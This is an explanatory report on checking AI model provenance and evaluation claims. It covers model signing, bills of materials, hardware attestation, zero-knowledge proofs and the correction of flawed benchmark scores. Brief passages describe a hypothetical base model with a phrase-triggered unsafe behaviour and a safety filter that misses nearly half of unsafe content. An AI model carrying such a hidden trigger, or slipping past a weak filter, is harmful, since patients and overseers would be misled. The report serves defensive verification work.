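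### Signed model files

A language model usually consists of several files. The largest hold the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Smaller ones hold settings and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model processes. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers them all with one signature. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first full version of the tools in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (April 2025).

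The signing program computes a hash of every file and signs the list of hashes. For MedAnswer, the list might look like this:

```
weights-1-of-2    sha256  41d0...
weights-2-of-2    sha256  b7e9...
settings          sha256  0c35...
tokenizer         sha256  e812...
```

If somebody changes a single weight, the hospital's check will fail, just as it would for a changed pixel in a signed picture.

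The developer chooses which key to sign with. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists certificates from a company's own authority, self-signed certificates, bare keys and Sigstore's short-lived certificates. A valid signature therefore means little until the hospital knows whose key to expect. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models which IBM identity the signature should carry, though it still calls the feature experimental. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalog.

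It also matters when the model is signed. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training workflow sign the model, as build workflows already do for software packages. The company can then notice in Sigstore's public log if an insider releases a model in its name. OpenSSF describes a prototype with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, that signs models automatically during upload. This is easier for authors but doesn't protect the model between training and upload. If somebody altered the file on Example Labs' server during that time, it would still get a valid signature.

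A model can learn something harmful from bad data even on a secure machine, so Google (2025) goes too far in saying that users can trust a signed model if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. An OMS signature contains no claim about training. Its format has room for notes, and in June 2025 its designers were planning to add training data sources and the model version. Without such notes, the signature can't be wrong about the base model because it doesn't mention one.

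### Signed accounts of how a model was made

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so that its users can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued in 2023 that such lists should also cover AI models and the data behind them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum elements of a bill of materials for AI, which add to those for ordinary software. The guidance is voluntary but could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

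Example Labs could put its bill of materials into an in-toto statement, the format that software developers use for build records. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a contributor to the OMS project called ralphbean points out that the model signature, the build record and the bill of materials all fit this format. Shortened, and with plain words in place of some identifiers, the statement for MedAnswer might look like this:

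```
"subject": [ { "name": "MedAnswer 2.0",
               "digest": { "sha256": "5f6a..." } } ],
"predicateType": "AI bill of materials",
"predicate": {
  "baseModel":    "Base 3.0",
  "trainingData": [ "medicine-leaflets", "pharmacist-answers" ],
  "safetyTests":  [ { "name": "dosage-test", "score": "94%" } ]
}
```

The digest ties the statement to the list of MedAnswer's files. Example Labs, or its build system, signs the whole statement. The hospital learns that the company made these claims about these files, but it has no evidence that the claims are true.

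The base model is the weakest part of this record because it is identified only by a name, "Base 3.0". Sharif, in an individual proposal to the IETF, criticizes CycloneDX and SPDX, the two common formats for bills of materials, for recording a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. He proposes a chain of signed statements, one for each stage from training data to the model's answers, with each statement referring to the one before. Such a chain would help the hospital if it contained the hash of the base model's files, which anyone could compare with the hash that the base model's publisher had signed. If it contained only a name, the hospital would have more signed claims but no better way to check them.

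### Hardware attestation, step by step

Some processors can supply evidence that doesn't depend on Example Labs' word. They can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering what happens inside. The processor computes a hash of the program, called a measurement, and signs it with a key the operator can't access. The key's certificate leads back to the company that makes the hardware or runs the platform.

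Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system at the University of Cambridge that uses this for safety tests. It allows the developer to keep its weights secret and the auditor to keep its questions secret. For MedAnswer, it would work as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. An enclave starts from a published program and generates a new key pair. The hardware signs the program's measurement together with the new public key.
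3. Example Labs and the auditor each check the hardware's signature and compare the measurement with that of the published program. Example Labs then encrypts the weights for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave decrypts both, computes their hashes and runs the test. The test code runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off area from which it can't interfere with the rest of the program.
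5. The hardware signs the hashes together with the score, and the enclave publishes the result in a public log.
6. When a patient later asks MedAnswer a question, another enclave loads the model and compares its hash with the one in the log. If they differ, it stops. If they match, it answers, and the hardware signs a statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the score.

The signed result from step 5 would contain something like this:

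```
program measurement:  7a2f...
model:                5f6a...
test code:            c3b8...
questions:            95ee...
score:                94%
```

The hospital learns that this program ran this test on this model and got this score. Step 6 also prevents anyone from accidentally putting an untested version of MedAnswer into service.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no access to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models, and produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of text) per second, against 202 on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary server without an enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. The paper's summary lists the extra cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure matches the price of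 the ordinary server. By the paper's prices, the enclave costs nearly 50 times as much as the GPU.

Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in protection to cut the overhead to about five times, but newer measurements are much lower. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on NVIDIA's B200 chips with and without protection. Protection slowed well-configured models by 1–3% and training on eight GPUs by 10–13%, while badly configured software lost 30–40%. Their company sells this kind of protection, but the comparison is fair because they changed only the protection setting between runs. They didn't measure how long attestation itself takes.

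In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) measured how much time attestation adds to a model evaluation. They ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on three small models in a protected environment and attested the results. This took 0.9–2.5% longer than the same protected run without attestation when the questions fit in memory, and 7.7–11.2% longer when the program read and hashed them one by one from disk. The signed statements from the processor and the GPU took only a second or two, so nearly all the extra time went into hashing.

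Cost is therefore no longer a strong objection to attested audits, at least for models that fit on the protected hardware. The limits on what these audits prove are more serious.

The Cambridge prototype had to use a quantized model, whose weights are rounded to four bits to save memory. This model answered 51.4% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the unrounded model on the GPU, though part of the difference came from how much text each could process at once. The system can attest that one model is a rounded version of the other, but not that they behave alike. An attested score for the rounded MedAnswer could therefore be genuine but wrong for the full model that patients use.

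The hospital also needs to know which measurement to expect. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends on the hardware, the vendor's attestation service and how current the list of approved measurements is. A hospital with an old list might accept an old version of a program, with a flaw that its maker has since fixed. Researchers have also broken several of these protected environments, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that their design alone doesn't protect them from an attacker with physical access to the machine.

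Even if the hardware and the list are sound, the attested program may not do its job well. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used an enclave to prove that a safety filter had run on an AI system's answers. One of the filters they tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content, so a user could receive a valid proof with an answer the filter should have stopped. The program also called an outside model over the internet, and the attestation covered that call but not what the outside company's computers did with it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such a proof as a proof of safety.

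### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a hardware maker. Example Labs publishes a commitment to MedAnswer's weights, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that the committed weights and the patient's question produce that answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

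Most of a model's computation consists of long sums of products, and many of these proofs use a method called sumcheck to verify such sums. Suppose f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, and Example Labs claims that the four values of f where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 11.

1. Example Labs sends the formula 5x + 3, which should equal f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The hospital puts in 0 and 1, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 11.
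2. The hospital picks a random number, say 4, for x. The formula gives 23, so f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) should be 23. Example Labs sends 7y + 8 for f(4, y). Putting in 0 and 1 gives 8 and 15, which do add up to 23.
3. The hospital picks another random number, say 5, for y. The second formula gives 43. The hospital calculates f(4, 5) = 8 + 15 + 20 = 43 and accepts the claim.

If the total were false, Example Labs would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the true and false formulas will almost certainly give different values at a random number from an enormous range. The method saves no work with four terms, but a sum of a billion terms needs only 30 rounds. Real proofs do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, and the commitment to the weights helps supply the value needed in the last step.

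Checking such a proof is cheap, but producing it is not. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, found that proving one layer of a model with seven billion weights took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. They also collected the costs that the builders of several systems report:

| System | What it proves | Size of the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass through the model | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
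| DeepProve | A whole generated text | 124 million weights | 174 tokens per minute |
| Attestable | A generated answer | 31 billion weights | 53 tokens per second |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | That a finished model reaches a stated result on the auditor's inputs | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds for 512 tokens |

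These figures come from different hardware and different levels of security, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The figure from Attestable, a company with no connection to *Attestable Audits*, is much better than the others. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that the company's system handles at most 16,000 tokens and rounds matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers. By August the company had not said which proof system it used, so outsiders couldn't examine its security.

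Proving time matters most for tests with many questions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B. At that rate, a test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each needing one pass through the model, would take about four and a half days to prove on one GPU. The paper also describes a much faster method that checks the values along one path through the network instead of every operation. Committing to a complete run takes 5.8 milliseconds, but the proof is 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and checking one path gives less assurance than checking every operation.

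*zkLLMPoT* (2026) may offer the most useful approach for audits. It proves how well a finished model does on chosen inputs, without covering how the company trained it. The computation required doesn't depend on the length of the training, and checking the proof takes less than half a second. However, the proof would give the hospital no information about MedAnswer's base model.

A zero-knowledge proof establishes that somebody carried out a computation as specified, but not that the specification measured the right thing. If the dosage test's answer key contains an error, the proof still confirms a score based on the wrong key. Xia and colleagues describe a subtler gap, in which a company keeps a model's official size but chooses weights that make most of the calculation pointless. The proof still verifies, although the customer is in effect getting a much smaller model.

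The software that produces the proofs can have bugs too. In the reworked version of zkLLM's public code that Xia and colleagues tested, nothing tied the values of the weights to the proved claim, so a proof still verified after they had altered the weights. They attribute the flaw to the code, not the mathematics, but a hospital's software would report a valid proof either way.

### A stale default in the build script

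Example Labs first built MedAnswer from Base 3.0. In June its engineers switched to the newer Base 3.1 and changed the location from which the build script loads the weights. The script also has a setting for the name of the base model, which nobody had ever filled in, because the default was right at the time:

```
base_files = settings["base_files"]               # now Base 3.1
base_name  = settings.get("base_name", "Base 3.0")  # old default
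```

The script fine-tuned Base 3.1 but wrote "Base 3.0" into the bill of materials. Example Labs' build system signed the bill, and the hospital checked everything it received.

| Check | What the software compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the model files | The files with the signed list of hashes | Passes, because these are the files that Example Labs released |
| Signed bill of materials | The signature, the certificate, the format and the hash of MedAnswer | Passes, because nobody has changed the bill and Base 3.0 is a real model |
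| Hardware attestation of the dosage test | The hashes of the program, model and test with the expected ones | Passes, because the test ran on MedAnswer and scored 94% |

A zero-knowledge proof of one of MedAnswer's answers would also pass, because it concerns only the finished weights. Running the build script in an enclave wouldn't necessarily help. The hardware would sign a statement that this script ran and wrote this bill of materials, which would be true even if the bill was wrong.

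In October, researchers discover that Base 3.1 gives dangerous dosage advice when a question contains a certain phrase. Its publisher warns everyone who has built on it. The hospital searches its bills of materials for Base 3.1, finds nothing and keeps MedAnswer in service. The signed bill leaves the hospital worse off than having no bill, because without one it would probably have asked Example Labs.

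Several kinds of evidence could still expose the error. The best is a hash of the base model's files, taken when the script loaded them. Chantasantitam and colleagues built a system that attests fine-tuning by signing hashes of the base model, the training settings, the data and the result. It added less than 2.3% to the running time on the three models they tried. If Example Labs had used it, the hospital could compare the base model's hash with the one the publisher had signed for Base 3.0, provided that both were computed in the same way, and would find that they didn't match. But the attestation would verify without this comparison, so someone has to think of making it.

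Example Labs' own records could also settle the matter, since the training log should show which files the script opened. If all three models are public, outsiders can get strong evidence without the company's help by comparing the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so MedAnswer's should be much closer to Base 3.1's than to Base 3.0's.

Testing how the model behaves gives weaker evidence, but it can be the first sign that something is wrong. In 2024 the developer Matt Shumer released Reflection 70B as a model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found the model performed like the older Llama 3 and clearly worse than Llama 3.1. Shumer blamed a problem with the upload, but Artificial Analysis couldn't reproduce his results through his private service either. A test like this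 casts doubt on the stated base model but doesn't prove which one the developer used, because bad fine-tuning can also make a good model worse.

Example Labs could have prevented the error by having the script compute the hash of the files it loads and look up the matching name. The company can correct the record more easily than the editing program's maker can correct the picture of the flooded street, because the weights of MedAnswer and both base models still exist. It can use them to establish what happened, then sign a new bill of materials for the same files. The signature on the model and the attested test score remain valid and accurate. The hospital's database will still list "Base 3.0" until the hospital replaces its copy of the old bill.

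## What should happen when a signed evaluation report turns out to be wrong?

An evaluation report is a statement that a given model, tested in a given way, produced a given result. The hospital considering MedAnswer has one that gives a score of 94% on the dosage test. That score can be wrong even if the signature is valid and the test run was attested. An evaluator that discovers the error has to reach people who hold signed copies, and those copies may still verify for years.

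### Five ways to be authentic and wrong

| What went wrong | Example | Would repeating the same test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty test items | The answer key lists a wrong dose, so MedAnswer loses points for right answers | No |
| Leaked answers | The training data included the questions and their answers | No, the score would be just as high |
| A bug in the test software | The program counts unfinished conversations as failures | No, unless the tester uses different software |
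| A different model version | Example Labs submits one version for testing and releases another | Yes, if the tester uses the released version |
| A conclusion stronger than the data | MedAnswer does well on multiple-choice questions, and the report calls it safe for patients | No, because the score is right |

Test software can change a score a lot even without a bug. In *Every Eval Ever*, a project to collect evaluation results in one format, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with one program and 48.8 with another. They treat both results as valid. They also note that the same weights can produce different outputs when different companies host them. A matching model hash therefore doesn't guarantee that patients get the behavior the evaluator tested.

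### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives the code and a description of the problem, and it succeeds only if its fix passes every hidden test. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers per task, and in August 2024 released the 500 they approved as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then cited their scores on it when announcing new models.

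In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, and in 26 they checked for features that the description never mentioned. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

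One task from the first group is to make a program read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't mention that name, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In a task from the second group, the original developer fixed three problems at once. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

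The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. If nobody could honestly solve the 82, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI also found leaked answers. It used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original developer's fix or details of the task word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a parameter, memorized from the software's release notes, that the tests required but the task description left out.

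Removing the bad tasks isn't enough to correct an old score, because flawed tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, asked other developers to do the same and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Scores in earlier announcements stayed as they were. Epoch AI still runs the benchmark and has marked its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed", but only people who visit that page will see the warning.

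Because OpenAI audited tasks that a model had failed, it was bound to find tests that reject good fixes but unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked people who maintain three of the projects whether they would accept fixes that had passed the tests, and concluded that they would reject many of them. Only four maintainers took part, and they covered 95 of the 500 tasks, so the exact share is uncertain. But even if every test is sound, a company can't conclude from an 80% score that a model can do 80% of such work.

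### Three corrections in 2026

Epoch AI also runs FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On May 11, 2026, it put a notice on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that it believed most of these findings. Corrected scores came on June 12 with a second version of the benchmark. Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had contained errors. The changelog on the new page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, lists these numbers and links to the old version.

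This is the best of the three corrections, mainly because Epoch AI warned its readers before it knew the right scores. But in the summary that opens its June 12 newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, it announced the new version and "a significant increase in AI math capabilities" without mentioning that the old version was faulty.

Models may have been right on some of the faulty problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes another set of mathematics problems, whose authors changed four of their answers during testing. In three cases, the new answer was the one GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

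METR's correction concerned the calculation and not the tasks. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model would complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. It fits this curve to the model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's program contained a penalty on steep curves that should not have been there. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks. With β = 1, its time horizon is 9 hours. If the penalty flattens the curve to β = 0.9 and it still passes through the same point, the horizon rises to 11.5 hours, although the model has done nothing more.

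Removing the penalty cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's explanation of March 20. The effect was smaller than METR's own uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in each direction, but it was largest for the newest models, which people were watching. METR had fixed the mistake on March 3 and added one line to the list of updates on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." The line gives no numbers, so for 17 days readers of that list couldn't tell how much the measurements had changed. Outsiders could still repeat the calculation, because METR publishes its code and data.

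In the third case, an outsider found the errors. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ranks AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions by itself. In one of its tests, an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the grading program ran only if a conversation ended in a particular way. HAL's general-purpose agent often ended its conversations differently, so HAL graded only 51% of them and stored the rest as failures. For an agent built for this test, it graded 98%. When Liu graded the ungraded conversations, the general-purpose agent's accuracy on 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%, and a 13-point gap between the two agents disappeared.

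Liu also found that HAL had counted some costs twice. The leaderboard listed one run at $149.98 when it had actually cost $74.99, and neither figure would have made a reader suspicious. The doubling affected 70 of the 134 runs that Liu could check, so it distorted comparisons between agents.

Liu reported the problems on September 3. HAL's maintainers confirmed them on October 7 and by then had put notes next to the affected numbers. They left the numbers and the downloadable records unchanged. Anyone who had downloaded the records in August, or copied a score into a paper, would not see the notes. Liu suggests putting a machine-readable list of known errors inside the dataset so that it goes wherever the data go.

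Corrections need checking too. Liu's first audit missed 73 conversations that the program had graded, and Liu posted a correction in November. Another benchmark, τ²-bench, has a command that regrades old results with new software. For four files about telephone customers, the command did not detect how the original test had worked, rebuilt it without some of its tools and produced scores 59 to 82 points too low. It printed warnings about individual steps but finished normally and gave a score. An evaluator that signed the new scores would have replaced correct reports with false ones.

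### Does anyone sign evaluation reports today?

Signed evaluation reports seem to exist only in research prototypes, such as the attested audits from Cambridge. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the evaluation services that Amazon, OpenAI and Google sold to their customers and found that none of them cryptographically signed its results. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing agents, still produces unsigned files that anyone handling them could edit, though its designers plan to add hashes and signatures. FrontierMath, METR's time horizons and HAL are all published on ordinary web pages.

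Before each step of a study of corrected texts, Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, hashed the plan and the scripts and had the hashes timestamped in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that is hard to alter. For three steps the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so it couldn't prove that the plan came first. Six of the study's own quality checks failed, and Gracia reports them all. The timestamps make it hard to rewrite the plan afterward but don't make the results more accurate.

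### A corrected score, field by field

Suppose an independent evaluator gives MedAnswer 500 harder questions, about patients who take several medicines at once. MedAnswer answers 310 correctly, or 62%, and the evaluator signs this report:

```
report:          EV-0417
model:           MedAnswer 2.0, sha256 5f6a...
test:            combined-medicines test, version 1.0
test software:   grader 3.2
date:            September 8, 2026
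result:          310 of 500 correct (62%)
status address:  the evaluator's page for EV-0417
supersedes:      none
```

In November the evaluator finds that 30 questions rest on outdated advice and have no single right answer. MedAnswer had failed all 30. Without them, the score is 310 out of 470, or 66%. The evaluator signs a new report:

```
report:          EV-0583
model:           MedAnswer 2.0, sha256 5f6a...
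test:            combined-medicines test, version 1.1
test software:   grader 3.2
date:            November 27, 2026
result:          310 of 470 correct (66%)
status address:  the evaluator's page for EV-0583
supersedes:      EV-0417, sha256 e04b...
reason:          removed 30 questions with faulty answers
```

The signature on EV-0417 still verifies. If the hospital requires a score of at least 65%, it will keep rejecting MedAnswer as long as it relies on the old report.

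| Field in the old report | How it helps the hospital find the correction |
|---|---|
| Model hash | It can search for newer reports on exactly the same files |
| Test version | It can match the report with a public notice that version 1.0 has faulty questions |
| Software version | It can do the same if the fault is in the grading program |
| Date | It can see that the report is older than the notice |
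| Status address | It can go straight to the evaluator's current position on this report |

The old report can't name its replacement, which didn't exist when the evaluator signed it. A hospital with just the old report can find the new one only through the status address or by searching a public log. The new report's `supersedes` field identifies the old one, so a hospital that has both can tell which one counts. The status address works only while the evaluator maintains the page, so the test version is a valuable second way to learn of a problem. Anyone can publish a notice about a faulty test, even if the evaluator has gone out of business.

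The test version also has to specify which questions the evaluator used. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the others don't work reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a test of software that detects harmful add-ons for agents, handles this by freezing each release, issuing a new one when a label is corrected, and calling for everyone to name the release along with the score.

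Even with all these fields, the hospital couldn't have worked out the corrected score from the old report and a notice about the faulty questions. The score could be anywhere from 59.6% (280 out of 470), if MedAnswer had passed all 30 faulty questions, to 66% (310 out of 470), if it had failed them all. To calculate the exact score, the hospital needs MedAnswer's result on each question. The evaluator can publish those results, or put their hash in the report and give the results to customers on request.

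Corrections can also change rankings. Suppose a rival model scored 63% (315 out of 500) and passed 15 of the 30 faulty questions. Its corrected score is about 64% (300 out of 470), which moves it from one point ahead of MedAnswer to two points behind. Differences this small mean little anyway, since a score of 62% on 500 questions has a margin of sampling error of about four points either way.

When looking for faulty questions, the evaluator should check a sample of the questions MedAnswer passed as well as the ones it failed. If it examined only the failed ones, as OpenAI did with o3, the correction could only raise the score.

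Batzner and colleagues propose similar rules for their collection, which covers more than 22,000 models. Nobody may change a record once the project has accepted it. A corrected record gets a new identifier, and the project adds a `superseded_by` field to the old one. If a result was a mistake, the project marks it as retracted and gives a reason but doesn't delete it, so that earlier analyses remain reproducible. The project can add these notes because it controls the database. They can't be added to a signed file on the hospital's computer, so that file needs a status address from the start.

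### What auditors, laboratories and journals do

Other professions have long had to withdraw signed work. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates auditors of listed companies, and its standard *AS 2905* covers auditors who learn something new after signing a report. The auditor has to act if the information is reliable, the facts existed on the date of the report, they would have changed the report, and people who would care are still relying on it. Normally the client issues revised accounts with a new auditor's report and explains the reason. If the investigation will take a long time, the client has to warn people not to rely on the old report. If the client refuses to disclose the problem, the auditor notifies each member of the client's board, then the regulators and everyone the auditor knows is relying on the report.

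Laboratories follow the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. European Accreditation's *50.1 Question on Amendments to reports (ISO/IEC 17025, clause 7.8.8)* quotes its rules on amended reports. A laboratory that amends a report has to identify the changed information clearly and, where appropriate, give the reason. A completely new report needs its own identifier and a reference to the one it replaces. In 2024 the committee responsible for the standard ruled that a new report need not show what has changed. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, disagrees, because readers would otherwise miss relevant information. It is right, at least for AI evaluations, because a hospital that sees a result change from 62% to 66% needs to know whether the model or the test has changed.

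European Accreditation also requires any change to a report to relate to the item the laboratory originally tested. An AI evaluator that followed this rule couldn't put a newer MedAnswer's score into a corrected version of the old report. The newer version would need a separate report with its own model hash.

For the 30 faulty questions, the audit rules would work like this:

1. On November 2, a pharmacist tells the evaluator that one answer is out of date. The evaluator confirms this and establishes that the fault already existed on September 8.
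2. On November 4, it finds more faulty questions and expects the score to change. It marks EV-0417 as under review at the status address and writes to Example Labs and the hospital that they should not rely on it for now.
3. On November 27, it signs EV-0583, gives the reason and marks the old report as replaced.
4. If Example Labs continues to advertise the old score, the evaluator tells the hospital, and any regulator involved, that the company may no longer use it.

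Example Labs would be glad to correct this score because the new one is higher. The last step matters when a correction lowers a score, since the company then has a reason to keep quiet. The evaluator also has to decide whether anyone still relies on an old report. PCAOB's *AS 2901*, which takes effect on December 15, 2026, generally treats a report as still in use if the company's latest required filing includes it. An evaluator could likewise assume that people rely on any score in a model's current documentation.

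Under the audit rules, an auditor has no duty to keep looking for errors after signing, and AI evaluation has the same gap. If OpenAI hadn't paid for its audit and Liu hadn't examined HAL's records, no rule of this kind would have applied.

When a journal retracts a paper, it relies mostly on a public notice and usually leaves the paper online, marked as retracted. Many authors evidently miss both the notice and the mark. In Gracia's random sample of 397 papers retracted at least two years earlier, 212 (53%) had citations from a year or more after the retraction. The typical paper had one, while a single paper had 637 of the 2,210 such citations. In *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*, 47% of all citations of the retracted papers came at least a year after the retraction.

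Some of those citations may be harmless, because an author can cite a retracted paper to criticize it. But *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites a study of biomedical articles by Hsiao and Schneider in which only 5.4% of the passages that cited a paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction. Papers do get fewer citations once they are retracted. In *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, the median fell from four before retraction to one afterward. Papers with "retraction" in their title fared no differently from the others. Many authors probably cite from a saved copy with the old title, much as a hospital would consult the report in its own files.

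Corrections can also fail to reach AI models. peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. In 79% of the cases Gracia checked, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Gracia also showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages, nearly all from EU law, and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models picked the corrected version 53% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. When each version came with its date and the words "original text" or "corrigendum", the four larger models were right 99–100% of the time. The date and the `supersedes` field would probably help an AI assistant that reads evaluation reports for a hospital in the same way.

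### Does a signature give weak results too much authority?

None of the errors in this section involved forgery, so a signature alone would not have prevented them, and it could have made some of them more persuasive. Self-reported results without any verification provide "very little confidence", according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). If a company signs its own score, the signature adds no evidence that the score is right, but a buyer who sees a check mark may assume that somebody has verified the test.

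*Position* (2026) argues for signed records of AI compliance on grounds of accountability, because a signature ties an error to whoever signed the record. That is useful when an evaluator stops showing old results. Since February 2026, Epoch AI's main chart for SWE-bench Verified has left out all results from before a major upgrade to its test software that significantly raised scores. Epoch AI explains this openly, but a less careful evaluator could drop embarrassing results without saying so. Customers with signed copies could still prove what the evaluator had claimed.

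The same permanence is the main danger. When Epoch AI corrects a web page, everyone who visits it gets the correction, but a signed file in a hospital's records stays as it was. An evaluator that signs reports without a status address therefore makes its mistakes harder to correct than if it had published the reports on a website.

Signing is worthwhile if the evaluator puts a status address in every report, names the exact test and software, and keeps the result for each question. The software that displays the report is just as important. For EV-0417, it should show the hospital that the evaluator signed the report on September 8 and replaced it on November 27 because 30 questions were faulty. If it shows only that the signature is valid, the hospital would be better off with an up-to-date, unsigned web page.
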